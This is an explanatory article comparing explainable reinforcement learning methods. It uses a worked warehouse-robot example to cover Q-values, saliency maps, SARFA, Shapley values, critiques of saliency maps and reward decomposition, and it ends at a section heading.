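# Explainable reinforcement learning methods compared by purpose, effect on performance, disadvantages and users

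## What is there to explain about a reinforcement learning agent?

Explainable reinforcement learning (XRL) is a branch of artificial intelligence research that develops methods to show people why a trained agent acts as it does and what it will do next. An agent here is a program that observes a situation, acts, and learns by trial and error from the numerical reward it receives. *A Survey on Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Cheng, Yu and Xing, 2025) lists successes of such agents in Atari games, Go, StarCraft II, robotics, communication networks and finance. Most of these agents rely on neural networks, whose inner workings people cannot easily understand.

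Milani, Topin and colleagues (2022), in *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, trace interest in the subject to a project by DARPA, the United States military's research agency. The project began with programs that learn from labelled data and later included reinforcement learning. The practical motive is that people who do not understand how an agent works find it hard to know when to step in and when to trust it. The field has grown quickly since then, and Saulières (2026), in *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, covers more than 250 papers.

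### States, actions, rewards and Q-values

Researchers describe the agent's task as a Markov decision process (MDP), which consists of a set of states (the situations that can arise), a set of actions, a transition function and a reward function. The transition function gives the probability of each next state after the agent takes a given action in a given state. The reward function gives the number the agent receives for that action. The agent usually knows neither function at the start and has to learn from what happens. A transition model, which can be given or learned, describes which states follow from each action and how likely they are.

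A policy is the rule the agent uses to choose an action in each state. It can specify one action or assign a probability to each. The return is the total reward the agent collects over an episode, which is one run of the task from start to finish. Designers often discount later rewards by multiplying a reward that arrives k steps from now by γᵏ, where γ is a number between 0 and 1. The goal of training is to find the policy with the highest expected return.

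Many explanation methods work with a further quantity, the Q-value. It is the return that the agent can expect if it takes action a in state s and follows its policy from then on:

Q(s, a) = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …], starting from state s with action a.

### A delivery robot at a junction

Suppose a warehouse robot has fetched a parcel and reached a junction where two aisles lead to the delivery point. The short aisle takes 4 steps and the long aisle takes 8. Half the time a person is standing in the short aisle, and if the robot enters anyway, it has a 30% chance of a collision. The long aisle has no collision risk. The robot receives a reward of 10 for delivery, −1 for each step and −20 for a collision. It still completes the delivery after a collision, and rewards are not discounted (γ = 1).

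The robot observes whether the short aisle is occupied. It also observes its battery level, which doesn't affect the rewards or anything that happens next.

Once the robot has entered an aisle, it has nothing left to decide, so the choice of aisle can count as one action. The Q-value of that action is then the expected reward from the junction to the delivery.

| | Short aisle | Long aisle |
|---|---|---|
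| Person in the short aisle | 10 − 4 − 0.3 × 20 = 0 | 10 − 8 = 2 |
| Short aisle clear | 10 − 4 = 6 | 10 − 8 = 2 |

The best policy takes the long aisle when the short one is occupied and the short aisle when it is clear. Its expected return from the junction is 4, the average of 2 and 6.

A Q-value is an average, so it can hide both the individual returns and the reasons for them. The Q-value of 0 for the occupied aisle averages a return of 6 on seven trips in ten and −14 on the other three. The 0 doesn't show that this route saves the robot four steps but adds risk.

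Q-learning, a basic training algorithm, arrives at such numbers by repeated correction. After each action it moves the old estimate part of the way towards the reward just received plus the best Q-value available in the next state, s′:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α(r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)).

The learning rate α sets how far the estimate moves. With α at one half and a starting estimate of 0, a first trip down the long aisle raises that aisle's estimate to 1, a second raises it to 1.5, and further trips bring it closer to 2. The algorithm stores only the current estimate, with no record of the trips that produced it or the reason for its value.

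### Why a trained policy is hard to read

The robot's table has four entries, and anyone can read it. *Critic-Driven Voronoi-Quantization for Distilling Deep RL Policies to Explainable Models* (2026) gives such a table as a simple example of a policy that is interpretable from the beginning, because with few states and actions, the user can look up the Q-values to see why the agent prefers an action.

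Once the robot has a camera, every different image is a different state, and no table can hold them all. Designers instead use a neural network, a long chain of arithmetic operations with many adjustable parameters. Some networks take in the state and output a Q-value for each action, and the agent picks the action with the highest value. Others output the action probabilities directly. In both cases, what the agent has learned is stored in the parameters. Qing, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *A Survey on Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, consider it intractable to explain the whole network by explaining its parameters one by one. Even an expert therefore cannot tell which features of the input the network uses or how it uses them. Their example is a navigation program that sends a driver on an odd detour without giving a reason, so the driver cannot tell whether it is a sensible way around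 a traffic jam.

Explanation methods already existed for neural network classifiers, which assign a label to an input such as a photograph, and some of these methods also work for reinforcement learning agents. An agent's single decision is much like a classification when the state is treated as the input and the action as the label. Milani and colleagues observe that a large share of XRL techniques rely on this similarity.

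The parallel has limits, though. A classifier learns from examples that come with the right answer, and its label for one photograph does not change the next photograph. An agent's action does change what the agent sees afterwards, and much of the reason for the action lies in later rewards or avoided penalties. For example, the robot in the long aisle takes four extra steps to avoid a collision, but an observer sees only the extra steps because the collision never happens.

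Long sequences of actions are also difficult to explain. In *Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, Gyevnar and Towers (2025) point out that agents commonly take hundreds or thousands of actions to reach a goal. A researcher given one explanation per action would have to read hundreds of them and might still not understand the larger rationale.

Some faults do not show up in any single action. *BXRL* (Rachum, Amitai and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical music recommender with millions of songs that plays *The Final Countdown* in answer to 10% of requests. The song is an acceptable choice each time and only the frequency is wrong, so no single recommendation contains a fault to explain. The paper makes the same point about warehouse robots that drive at each other at high speed and turn aside at the last moment. An explanation of one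 near miss may fit that episode without explaining why the robots keep behaving this way.

### Kinds of explanation, and how faithful they are

An intrinsic explanation comes from an agent designed to be readable, such as one whose policy is a small set of rules. A post-hoc explanation comes from a separate method applied after training, usually to a neural network. *TREX* (2026) presents this division and the one between local and global explanations as a common way to classify explanation methods.

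*Critic-Driven Voronoi-Quantization for Distilling Deep RL Policies to Explainable Models* adds a group that does not fit this classification, methods that change the training algorithm so that it produces explanations during training. The owner of a finished agent can still apply a post-hoc method but would have to retrain the agent to use one of these.

A local explanation covers one decision, such as why the robot took the long aisle on this trip. A global explanation describes the whole policy, such as that the robot avoids the short aisle when someone is in it. Explanations can also cover a sequence of actions, such as one complete delivery. Saulières counts 176 works that explain policies, 90 that explain single actions and only 13 that explain sequences.

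Fidelity is how closely an explanation matches what the agent computes or does. It matters because a false explanation can sound reasonable. "The delivery robot took the long way because its battery was full" is plausible but wrong, since the battery level has no bearing on the best choice. Milani and colleagues warn against such rationalisations, which may raise people's trust in an agent without giving them any grounds for it.

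Researchers measure fidelity in more than one way. Cheng and colleagues describe a test for explanations that mark certain inputs or moments as critical. The experimenter removes or disturbs those inputs or moments and checks whether the agent's return drops sharply. Removing the rest should make little difference. For a surrogate, a simpler model trained to imitate the agent's policy, researchers can count how often the two choose the same action. If a surrogate of the delivery robot always takes the short aisle, it agrees with the best policy half the time.

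### Five families of methods

Rachum and colleagues, drawing on philosophy and psychology, note that people who ask "why this?" generally mean "why this rather than that?", and that the useful answer depends on the unspoken alternative. Someone who asks why the robot took the long aisle may mean "rather than the short one, which is quicker", and the answer is that the risk of a collision outweighs the four steps saved. Someone else may mean "rather than the short one, which it took a minute ago", and the answer is that a person has since walked into the short aisle.

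Each of the five families of methods below explains something different about an agent, so explanations of the same decision from two families can differ without contradicting each other.

| Family | General question | Question about the robot |
|---|---|---|
| Feature importance | Which parts of the input led to this action? | Was it the person or the battery level? |
| Reward decomposition | Which rewards was the agent trading against each other? | How much did time count, and how much did safety? |
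| Transition-model explanations | What does the agent expect to happen next? | What would probably happen in the short aisle? |
| Decision trees trained by imitation | Can a readable model copy the policy? | Which rule reproduces the choice of aisle? |
| Policy summaries | How does the agent behave over whole tasks? | What does a delivery look like from start to finish? |

VIPER, which trains a decision tree on a network's choices, belongs to the tree family. TLdR and ISA, which describe a task as a sequence of subgoals, are policy summaries.

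Researchers have no agreed way of sorting these methods. Cheng and colleagues divide them by whether they explain features, states, training data or the model itself. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning (XRL)*, a literature review of 189 studies, proposes another taxonomy again. The scheme of Milani and colleagues is one that later surveys keep discussing. It has three categories:

- Feature importance covers the immediate context of a single action.
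- Learning process and MDP covers the experiences in training, and the parts of the decision process such as rewards and transitions, that led to the agent's behaviour.
- Policy level covers long-term behaviour.

Reward decomposition and transition-model explanations both fall under "learning process and MDP", and policy summaries fall under "policy level". More surprisingly, Milani and colleagues put decision trees, including VIPER's, under "feature importance" with saliency maps, images that mark the parts of the input that mattered most. They do this because a tree shows exactly which features, at which values, lead to each action.

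But a tree is also a complete policy, so it can control the robot, unlike a saliency map. Saulières therefore places readable policies among the explanations of policy, reasoning that the explanation of any single action follows from them. Rachum and colleagues, who line up the categories of three surveys, do the same. Qing and colleagues object more broadly that the three categories overlap, so some methods belong in two. There is a strong case for treating trees as a separate family in a comparison that includes the effect on the agent's return, because replacing the network with a tree can change that return. "Feature importance" then keeps its narrow meaning, a score for how much each part of the input affected an action or a value.

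Two approaches fall outside the five families. Training-data attribution traces a result back to the data behind it. For example, in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback to Improve Alignment*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) look for the human preference judgements that led a language model to give a bad answer. Counterfactual states show the smallest change to a situation that would make the agent act differently. For the robot at an occupied aisle, that change is removing the person.

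### What "performance" can mean

Choosing between the families of methods requires knowing the purpose, effect on performance, disadvantages and users of each. Purpose and users are closely linked. Gyevnar and Towers note that an explanation built for finding faults will help a researcher but fail to give end users the right amount of trust. Developers, domain experts, end users, affected people and auditors each have their own questions.

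"Performance" needs more care, because people use the word for at least three different quantities.

In reinforcement learning, "performance" ordinarily means the agent's return, and the unqualified word is best kept for that meaning. A saliency map made after training does not change the return, because the same network still chooses the actions. A tree that replaces the network may achieve a lower return. A method that changes the training may produce a different agent, whose return could be higher or lower.

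An explanation method may not affect the agent's return but still take too long to help a person who has to decide quickly whether to stop a robot. Saulières describes a benchmark for feature-importance methods that records computation time alongside fidelity and stability.

An explanation can also be judged by how well people do with it. Gyevnar and Towers want researchers to measure this by what people can do, for example whether they can predict the agent's next action or pick out its goal from a list. They consider reports of satisfaction insufficient, since a person may feel well informed and still predict badly. Tests with people take a lot of time and staff, which *XRL-Bench* (2024) gives as one reason to concentrate on fidelity and stability. Its other reason is that people tend to favour simple explanations, so relying heavily on their judgement may reward persuasiveness. This objection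 applies more to opinion surveys than to prediction tests, where a persuasive but false explanation should lead to wrong predictions. Of the 238 papers that Saulières places squarely within XRL, 55 include a user study.

Only 55 of the 238 compare their explanations with those of another XRL method, so most comparisons between families have to rely on experiments with different agents and tasks. Those tasks are mostly games, simulated control problems and planning puzzles, though Milani and colleagues mention work on real healthcare data. Simulated tasks are easy to repeat, and failures in them hurt nobody. They also tend to have clear rules and a known reward, which a real warehouse with people walking about may not have.

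## Which parts of the input led to this action?

When the delivery robot takes a longer route to avoid a person in an aisle, a feature-importance method should give the person a high score and the battery level a score of zero. If the input is an image, researchers usually draw the scores as a coloured layer over it, called a saliency map.

### Gradients and blurred patches

One way to score a pixel is to compute the gradient, the slope of the network's output with respect to that pixel. A steep slope means a slight change in the pixel would change the output a lot. Gradients are quick to compute, but Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2017), in *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*, found gradient maps hard to interpret. They argue that this is because changing an image in the direction of the gradient tends to produce one that could not occur in the game. Layer-wise relevance propagation,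 a related technique, starts with the output and divides it among the neurons of each earlier layer in turn, keeping the total constant, until every pixel has a share.

Perturbation methods change part of the input on purpose and measure how far the output moves. They need only the network's inputs and outputs, so they work on any agent. The simplest version covers a patch of the image with a grey square, but the square adds a colour and edges of its own, and the network may react to those. Greydanus and colleagues blur the patch instead, which makes the position of an object uncertain and adds as little as possible. Their procedure for one frame of a game has four steps:

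1. Make a blurred copy A of the whole frame I.
2. Choose a point and build a mask M, which is close to 1 at that point and falls towards 0 further away.
3. Mix the two images pixel by pixel: I′ = I × (1 − M) + A × M. The result is the original frame with one blurred patch.
4. Feed both frames to the network and compare the outputs: S = ½ ‖π(I) − π(I′)‖².

π(I) is the list of numbers, one per action, that the network converts into action probabilities. The score S is half the sum of the squared differences between the lists for the original and blurred frames. Greydanus and colleagues score every fifth pixel in each direction, so an 80 × 80 pixel frame needs 256 blurred versions. They make a second map the same way for the network's estimate of the return.

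In the Atari game Pong, the researchers' agent beat the built-in opponent more than 95% of the time, often with a shot that the opponent could not reach. Saliency maps suggested that, as the ball approached, almost nothing affected the agent's actions except its own paddle. From watching it play, the researchers had first thought that it lured the opponent to the bottom of the screen and then aimed at the top. After seeing the maps, they concluded that the opponent's movements were so predictable that the agent had learned a fixed series of actions, which would probably fail against a different opponent.

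### Changes specific to the chosen action

The blur score rises when the output for any action changes, even an action unrelated to the choice. *Explain Your Move* (Puri, Verma et al., 2019) gives the example of a chess position in which White wins material by moving a bishop. The white queen plays no part in the tactic, but older methods mark it as important because removing it makes every move look worse. They also mark a black pawn whose removal only makes a different bishop move look better.

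Their method, SARFA, combines two measurements. It first converts the Q-values into relative values that add up to 1:

P(s, a) = exp Q(s, a) / Σ exp Q(s, a′), with the sum over all actions a′.

Specificity is the fall in the relative value of the chosen action â when a feature is missing, Δp = P(s, â) − P(s′, â), where s′ is the changed state. The queen scores low here because her removal affects all moves about equally. Relevance depends on the other actions. SARFA works out their relative values without â, before and after the change, and measures the difference D between the two sets (the Kullback–Leibler divergence). It then sets K = 1/(1 + D), so K is low when the change reshuffles the other actions, as it does for the pawn. The final score is the harmonic mean of the two, which is low if either is low:

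S = 2KΔp / (K + Δp).

The robot example shows how much the choice of score matters. Erasing the person from the robot's view raises the short aisle's Q-value from 0 to 6 and leaves the long aisle's at 2. The table compares three scores: the blur score, calculated here with Q-values in place of the network's outputs; an earlier score by Iyer and colleagues, which uses only the chosen action's Q-value; and SARFA.

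| Score | Person | Battery |
|---|---|---|
| Change in all outputs (Greydanus and colleagues) | 18 | 0 |
| Change in the chosen action's Q-value (Iyer and colleagues) | 0 | 0 |
| SARFA | 0.93 | 0 |

The middle row gives the person a score of zero, even though the person is the only reason for the detour. The person makes the short aisle worse but doesn't affect the long one, so a score based only on the chosen action, the long aisle, leaves out the comparison between the two that led to the choice.

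To test SARFA, Puri and colleagues asked three strong players to mark the pieces that mattered in 100 chess puzzles. SARFA's scores matched the players' marks better than the two older methods' scores did. This is good evidence that people will find the maps sensible, but weaker evidence of the maps' fidelity to the program, because a chess program may find the right move for reasons no human player would give.

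### Attention maps

Attention is a network layer that gives each region of the image a weight and passes on mainly the regions with high weights. These weights can serve as a saliency map, so no separate explanation method is needed. In *Towards Interpretable Reinforcement Learning Using Attention Augmented Agents*, Mott, Zoran and colleagues (2019) built such a layer into Atari agents as a bottleneck, so the agent has to query the image for the information it uses. They found that the agents learned separate queries for places and for kinds of object.

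A high weight shows that information from a region reached the rest of the network, but not what the network did with it. For example, the robot could give the person a high weight and then choose the same aisle whether or not anyone was there.

### Shapley values

Removing one feature at a time can miss features that matter when they carry the same information. Suppose the robot has two cameras and both show the person. Hiding either image changes nothing because the other still shows the person, so both cameras get a score of zero. Shapley values avoid this because they are computed over every combination of features.

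Lloyd Shapley introduced Shapley values in 1953 to divide a joint payoff fairly among the players of a cooperative game. *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (Beechey, Smith and Şimşek, 2025) illustrates them with a parliament of 100 members in which three parties hold 49, 49 and 2 seats. Any two parties together have a majority and no party has one alone, so each has a Shapley value of one third, including the party with 2 seats.

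For an agent, the features of the state are the players. Let v(C) be the output when only the features in the set C are known. With n features, the share of feature i is

φᵢ = Σ [ |C|! (n − |C| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(C ∪ {i}) − v(C) ],

where the sum runs over all sets C that leave out i, and |C| is the number of features in C. In plain terms, imagine revealing the features one by one in a random order. The Shapley value is the average change in the output at the moment when feature i appears.

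Shapley proved that only this formula meets four conditions:

- Efficiency: the shares add up to the difference between knowing everything and knowing nothing.
- Linearity: the shares for a weighted mix of two games are the same mix of the shares for each.
- Symmetry: features that always make the same difference get equal shares.
- Nullity: a feature that never makes a difference gets zero.

For the robot in front of the occupied aisle, the output is the long aisle's value minus the short aisle's. This difference is 2 − 0 = 2 in the occupied state and 2 − 6 = −4 in the clear state. Each state occurs half the time, so the average difference without information about the state is −1.

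| Known features | v(C) |
|---|---|
| None | −1 |
| Battery only | −1 |
| Person only | 2 |
| Both | 2 |

Learning about the person raises the lead by 3 whether it comes before or after learning the battery level, so the person gets 3 and the battery gets 0. These values add up to the lead's full change from −1 to 2.

Erasing the person from the image would have reduced the lead by 6, from 2 to −4. That calculation compares an occupied aisle with a clear one, whereas the Shapley value compares an occupied aisle with not knowing whether it is occupied. Both are correct, but a reader needs to know which comparison a score is based on.

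### Explaining an action, a return or a prediction

Beechey and colleagues separate three things that a feature can affect: behaviour (the probability of an action), outcome (the return that the agent actually collects), and prediction (the return that the agent or an observer expects). For the robot at the occupied aisle, the person's share is different for each.

| Quantity | Person unknown | Person known | Person's share |
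|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour: probability of taking the long aisle | ½ | 1 | +½ |
| Outcome: expected return from this junction | 1 | 2 | +1 |
| Prediction: forecast of the return | 4 | 2 | −2 |

In the first two rows, a robot that can't tell whether the aisle is occupied takes each aisle half the time and averages 1 when the aisle is occupied, so seeing the person improves its result. In the last row, however, an observer who knows nothing about the aisle forecasts the overall average of 4, then lowers the forecast to 2 after learning that someone is standing there.

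*Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (Beechey et al., 2023) showed that Shapley values of a value function explain only the function's predictions, not how the agent performs. According to Beechey and colleagues, many earlier applications of Shapley values left it unclear whether they were explaining the agent's behaviour, its performance or the value function's predictions.

Defining v(C) also requires deciding how to handle unknown features, because a trained policy has no defined output for a partial state. *ReShap* (2026), which uses Shapley values to train a readable surrogate, warns that masking features can produce states unlike any the agent has met. Beechey and colleagues average the policy's output over the visited states that match the known features. This keeps the states realistic but can give credit to a feature that the agent ignores.

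Suppose the battery is low exactly when the aisle is occupied, because both happen at the end of a shift. The aisle's state can now be inferred from the battery level alone, so v(battery only) rises from −1 to 2, and the two features get 1.5 each. A developer might wrongly conclude that the robot uses its battery level to choose an aisle. Filling in unknown features independently of the known ones instead returns the battery's share to 0, but this also includes combinations that never occur, such as a full battery and an occupied aisle. Researchers disagree about which version is better. For finding out what a network uses, the independent version has the advantage that an unused feature always gets zero.

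### Why exact values are expensive, and how to approximate them

Every feature is either known or unknown, so n features give 2ⁿ combinations. The robot's two features give 4, and 36 features give about 69 billion. Each combination also needs an average over states, so the work for one explanation grows with 2ⁿ times the number of states.

*Approximating Shapley Explanations in Reinforcement Learning* (Beechey and Şimşek, 2025) replaces most of this work with two neural networks. The first is trained to predict the agent's action probabilities from states with random features hidden. Many complete states can match the visible features, so the best prediction is the average over those states, which is v(C). The second network takes a complete state and outputs a share for every feature. Training adjusts these shares until, for as many sets C as possible, the shares of the features in C add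 up to v(C) minus the value with no features known. A final correction spreads any remaining difference equally over the features. After training, one pass through the second network gives all the shares for a state.

This method, FastSVERL, was tested on versions of the code-breaking game Mastermind. One version, with 8 features and 53 states, was small enough to compute the exact values, and the mean squared error fell below 0.01. That still allows a typical error of nearly 0.1, which would matter for a feature whose true share is small. Errors in the first network also carried over into the second. A variant that replaces the first network with randomly sampled states avoided this and halved the training time.

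In versions with 24 to 36 features, both networks settled after roughly two million updates in total, regardless of size. Nobody can compute the exact values for games of this size, so stable training does not prove accuracy. In a sample position, however, the unused rows of the board got shares close to zero, as the nullity condition requires, which is encouraging. Continuous states, such as camera images, remain difficult because an agent's stored experience covers them only sparsely.

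### The case against reading saliency maps as explanations

*Exploratory Not Explanatory* (Atrey, Clary and Jensen, 2019) reviewed a set of 90 papers and found 11 that used saliency maps to support claims about agents, 46 claims in all. Every claim treated the bright regions as the agent's focus of attention, and 40 also explained the agent's behaviour. Only 3 of the 46 (7%) came with further experimental evidence. Some were impossible to test, such as the claim that an agent had noticed a diver but mistook it for an enemy.

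Atrey and colleagues propose a fixed form for such claims: if a certain object is salient, then the agent has learned to recognise something, and this results in a certain behaviour. A claim in this form implies how the agent will behave when the situation changes. They created changed situations in ToyBox, a version of several Atari games in which researchers can move objects and edit the score. The game still draws the picture after these edits, whereas blurring creates a picture that the game could never show. They tested three claims on agents trained with one algorithm, using gradient, perturbation and object-based maps.

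In Breakout, the player bounces a ball against a wall of bricks, and strong agents often open a tunnel through one side. Saliency maps highlight this tunnel, which suggests that the agent has learned to aim at tunnels. If so, the maps should also highlight a tunnel elsewhere in the wall. Atrey and colleagues shifted the bricks sideways and found that saliency on the tunnel weakened when the bricks moved one way and grew when they moved the other. Moving the ball and paddle along with the tunnel did not restore the original pattern.

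In Amidar, a maze game similar to Pac-Man, the displayed score was often as salient as the player's figure, so the agent might have been using the score to guide its route. The researchers changed the score in four ways: resetting it at intervals, replacing it with random numbers, freezing it and making it count down. The agent's return fell by different amounts, often because it died early, but saliency on the score stayed close to the original pattern. The correlation between the change in saliency and the change in return was between 0.04 and 0.27, and only one result was statistically significant.

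Measurements over 1,000 frames did not support another impression from Amidar, that enemies become more salient as they approach, as if the agent were watching out for them. Only two of the five enemies showed a clear relationship between distance and saliency. Both relationships were weak, and one enemy became more salient as it approached while the other became less so. When the researchers changed the enemies' positions, all the correlations were close to zero.

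Atrey and colleagues concluded that saliency maps can suggest hypotheses but can't confirm them. The maps may still have measured the networks correctly. The Breakout agent may have depended on the pixels of that particular tunnel, and the mistake was to assume that it had a general idea of tunnels. In Amidar the score did affect the agent, as the map indicated, but the score's brightness on the map didn't show which changes to it would harm the agent's play. Much of the criticism is therefore about how people interpret the maps. If a map highlights the person in the robot's aisle, the robot might be avoiding people, or it might be avoiding yellow safety vests. Finding out which would require testing the robot with a person who isn't wearing a vest.

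### Randomisation checks and perturbation benchmarks

A more basic check tests whether a saliency map depends on what the network has learned. Adebayo and colleagues devised it for image classifiers. It replaces the network's learned parameters with random numbers, one layer after another. If the map hardly changes, it can't be showing what the network learned. Huber, Limmer and André (2021), in *Benchmarking Perturbation-based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents*, applied the check to five perturbation methods, using 1,000 states from each of four Atari games.

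Most of the methods passed the check. The blur method of Greydanus and colleagues did poorly on the output layer, which has the most direct influence on the action. Its maps depended much more on that layer when Huber and colleagues scored only the chosen action, but that kind of score gives a zero to the person in the robot example. Passing the check rules out one serious fault but doesn't show whether the map picks out the reason for the choice.

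Huber and colleagues also measured fidelity directly. They started from a completely obscured image, uncovered the pixels in the order of importance given by the map, and recorded how quickly the network's output for its original action recovered. With a good map, the output should recover early. The results depended heavily on how they obscured the image. The table gives the average scores for the Pac-Man agent when the output is the Q-value; higher is better.

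| Order of uncovering | Starting from a black image | Starting from random noise |
|---|---|---|
| Map made with black patches | 3.08 | 0.54 |
| Map made with grey patches | 0.32 | 2.98 |
| Random order | 0.53 | 0.85 |

Each map scored much better than a random order in one test and worse in the other, and scores varied greatly from state to state. No method was best throughout. SARFA was best at finding what made the chosen action better than the alternatives, while covering patches with a plain colour was better at finding what affected the overall value of the state. Users therefore have to decide which of the two they want to know.

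The difficulty also arises outside games. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026), a study of breast scans, notes that such tests are sensitive to the size of the perturbed patches and to what replaces them. It also cites Hooker and colleagues, who removed the pixels that explanation methods had ranked as important and retrained the classifier. Several of the methods did little better than random rankings.

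Shapley values address a different part of the criticism. The quantity they divide is defined exactly, and anyone who accepts the four conditions and uses the same v(C) must get the same numbers. This leaves much less room for interpretation in how a score is calculated, but people can still misinterpret the score, as the battery example shows.

### How far recent work has met the criticism

*Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Beylier, Selder and colleagues, 2025) is the most direct reply to Atrey and colleagues. Its method adds up the saliency of all the pixels belonging to an object, such as the ball or the paddle, and averages the total over a fixed set of images. This gives one number per object instead of a picture that is open to interpretation. The paper tracks these numbers through training. Because the images stay the same, any change must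 come from the network and can't be a side effect of an object's size or colour.

They then compare agents trained under different conditions, repeat the main analyses with other saliency methods, and change the environment to test whether the agents' behaviour fits the numbers. In Breakout, for example, they recoloured the bricks and altered the score display. They report that different training algorithms led agents to rely on different objects, and that some agents in a simulation of human movement depended too much on redundant senses. These differences corresponded to measurable changes in behaviour. The procedure includes the kind of experiment that 43 of the 46 earlier claims lacked, but it takes much more work than looking at a saliency map, and someone must label the objects first.

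No one has yet produced a trained agent whose true reasons are fully known. Greydanus and colleagues came close in one experiment by adding pixels to the screen that revealed an expert's next move, so they knew what an agent trained on those frames could exploit. Maier, Bayer and Krauss (2026), in *A Differentiable Atari VCS*, argue that without such knowledge, researchers cannot tell when a plausible explanation is wrong. They rebuilt the Atari console in software so that gradients can pass through it, and their versions match a standard emulator exactly on 64 games. Researchers can now trace a pixel back to the program code that produced it and compare an explanation method's result with the known mechanism.

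This is a demanding test for explanation methods, but it concerns the console's mechanism and doesn't reveal why a neural network pressed a button. So far the idea has been demonstrated only on the path from the joystick to the screen, and it hasn't been used to rank saliency methods. Failing on the console would be a reason to doubt a method, but a method that passed could still fail on an agent.

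Some faults can't be seen in any single decision. For these, Rachum and colleagues suggest calculating Shapley values for a number that measures how strongly a policy shows a certain behaviour, such as driving fast towards people. They have not implemented the idea.

### Effect on performance and computing time

Computing feature importance for a trained agent takes time but doesn't reduce the agent's return. Huber and colleagues measured between a fraction of a second and 34 seconds per saliency map on a single graphics card, depending on the method and its settings. Covering the image with patches one pixel wide took about 11 seconds, and using patches two pixels wide took about 3. Several seconds per map is acceptable for studying a recorded mistake but too slow for supervising a moving robot.

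FastSVERL gives its answer almost at once but needs the long training beforehand. One version of the method explains outcomes by collecting new experience in which the agent acts as though it could not see certain features. The delivery robot would then sometimes choose an aisle without regard to the person standing in it, so the data should come from a simulator. Another version avoids this risk by reusing stored experience, but the stored trips must cover the relevant situations.

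Building attention into the network, by contrast, requires training a new agent, whose return may differ. Mott and colleagues report returns on Atari games that were competitive with the best models of the time. *Free-Lunch Saliency via Attention in Atari Agents* (2019) describes a similar attempt to combine readable maps with high returns in six games. Such results suggest that a large loss of return is avoidable, at least in Atari games, but they don't guarantee the same for other tasks. The maps also need testing, because 9 of the 46 claims that Atrey and colleagues collected rested on attention, and none of the 9 had experimental support.

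## Which rewards was the agent trading against each other?

Feature importance can show that the delivery robot detoured because of the person, but not what the robot gains or gives up by detouring. Reward decomposition can show this trade-off. The designer splits the reward into named components, such as delivery, time and collisions, and the agent learns a separate Q-value for each.

The size of a reward in the reward function doesn't show how much it affects the agent's choices. In *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Septon, Huber and colleagues (2022) trained agents to play Ms. Pac-Man with a reward of 1 for a normal pill and 20 or more for a ghost. Without further weighting, the agent concentrated on the pills because the maze contains so many.

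### Splitting the Q-value

Researchers first split rewards to speed up learning. In 2019, Juozapaitis, Koul and colleagues, in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Reward Decomposition*, used the same idea to explain decisions. They write the reward as a sum of components:

R(s, a) = Σ Rᵢ(s, a).

Each component i has its own Q-value, Qᵢ(s, a), which counts only rewards of that type. The agent adds these Q-values, Q(s, a) = Σ Qᵢ(s, a), and takes the action with the highest total. The table gives the robot's values when a person is standing in the short aisle.

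| Component | Long aisle | Short aisle | Long minus short |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delivery | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Time | −8 | −4 | −4 |
| Collision | 0 | −6 | +6 |
| Total | 2 | 0 | +2 |

The last column shows the chosen action's value minus the alternative's for each reward component. Juozapaitis and colleagues call this a reward difference explanation (RDX) and draw it as a bar chart. Delivery is the largest component for either aisle, but it cancels out because it is the same for both. The robot takes four more steps to avoid an expected collision penalty of 6.

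### The smallest sufficient set of reasons

A chart with many bars is hard to read, so Juozapaitis and colleagues also define a minimal sufficient explanation (MSX). It has two parts, one for advantages and one for disadvantages.

1. Add up the sizes of all the chosen action's disadvantages to get d.
2. Find the smallest set of advantages that adds up to more than d. Taking the advantages from largest to smallest until they exceed d is enough to find it.
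3. Add up that set without its smallest member to get v.
4. Find the smallest set of disadvantages that adds up to more than v. These disadvantages show why none of the selected advantages could be left out.

For the robot, d is 4 and the collision advantage is 6, so collision alone is a sufficient reason. Removing it leaves v = 0, which is less than the time disadvantage of 4, so the explanation is "less collision risk, despite more time".

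The method is more useful with more components. Suppose the warehouse also rewards quiet, low floor wear, keeping clear of other robots and avoiding tight turns. The long aisle's advantages are collision 6, quiet 3 and floor wear 1, and its disadvantages are time 4, other robots 3 and tight turns 0.5. Collision and quiet total 9, which is enough to outweigh the disadvantages' total of 7.5. Without quiet, v is 6. Time and other robots total 7, which exceeds v, so the explanation leaves out floor wear and tight turns.

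Sometimes every reason is necessary, so the MSX is no shorter than the full chart. If the chosen action has no disadvantages, Juozapaitis and colleagues leave both sets empty.

### Why the components must share one policy

The component values add up to the true Q-value only if they all describe the same future behaviour. Suppose the robot is about to reach the junction and can't yet see whether the short aisle is occupied. Under its best policy, it will take the long aisle half the time, so its expected reward is −6 for time and 0 for collisions. With 10 for delivery, the total is 4.

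Now suppose each component learns separately, as if its own reward were the only one. The time component predicts −4, the value if the robot always takes the short aisle. The collision component predicts 0, the value if the robot always avoids people. The total is now 6, which no policy can achieve on average. If a back corridor just before the junction offered a guaranteed return of 5, the robot would wrongly pass it by.

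The training algorithms differ in the next action that they assume when they update a component:

| Algorithm | Next action assumed in the update |
|---|---|
| Hybrid Reward Architecture (HRA) | The best action for that component alone |
| Decomposed SARSA | The action that the agent takes next, including random exploration |
| Decomposed Q-learning (drQ) | The action with the highest total over all components |

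HRA has the problem just described. *Q-Decomposition for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Russell and Zimdars, 2003) had already shown that separate Q-learning for each component leads to worse overall behaviour, and that SARSA avoids this. But SARSA's values include the agent's random exploration, which designers usually switch off after training. If the robot picked an aisle at random on 10% of its training trips, its expected collision penalty before the junction would be −0.15 instead of 0. This error is small, but it could be larger where one wrong step is disastrous.

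In drQ, the agent finds the best overall next action, a⁺, then moves each component value Qᵢ towards rᵢ + γQᵢ(s′, a⁺), where rᵢ is the reward of type i just received. Juozapaitis and colleagues proved that the component values converge to their correct values under the best policy if the agent keeps trying every action in every state and the learning rate falls suitably. The proof covers values stored in a table, so the accuracy of the neural network version they also built has to be checked by experiment.

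### Effects on learning and return

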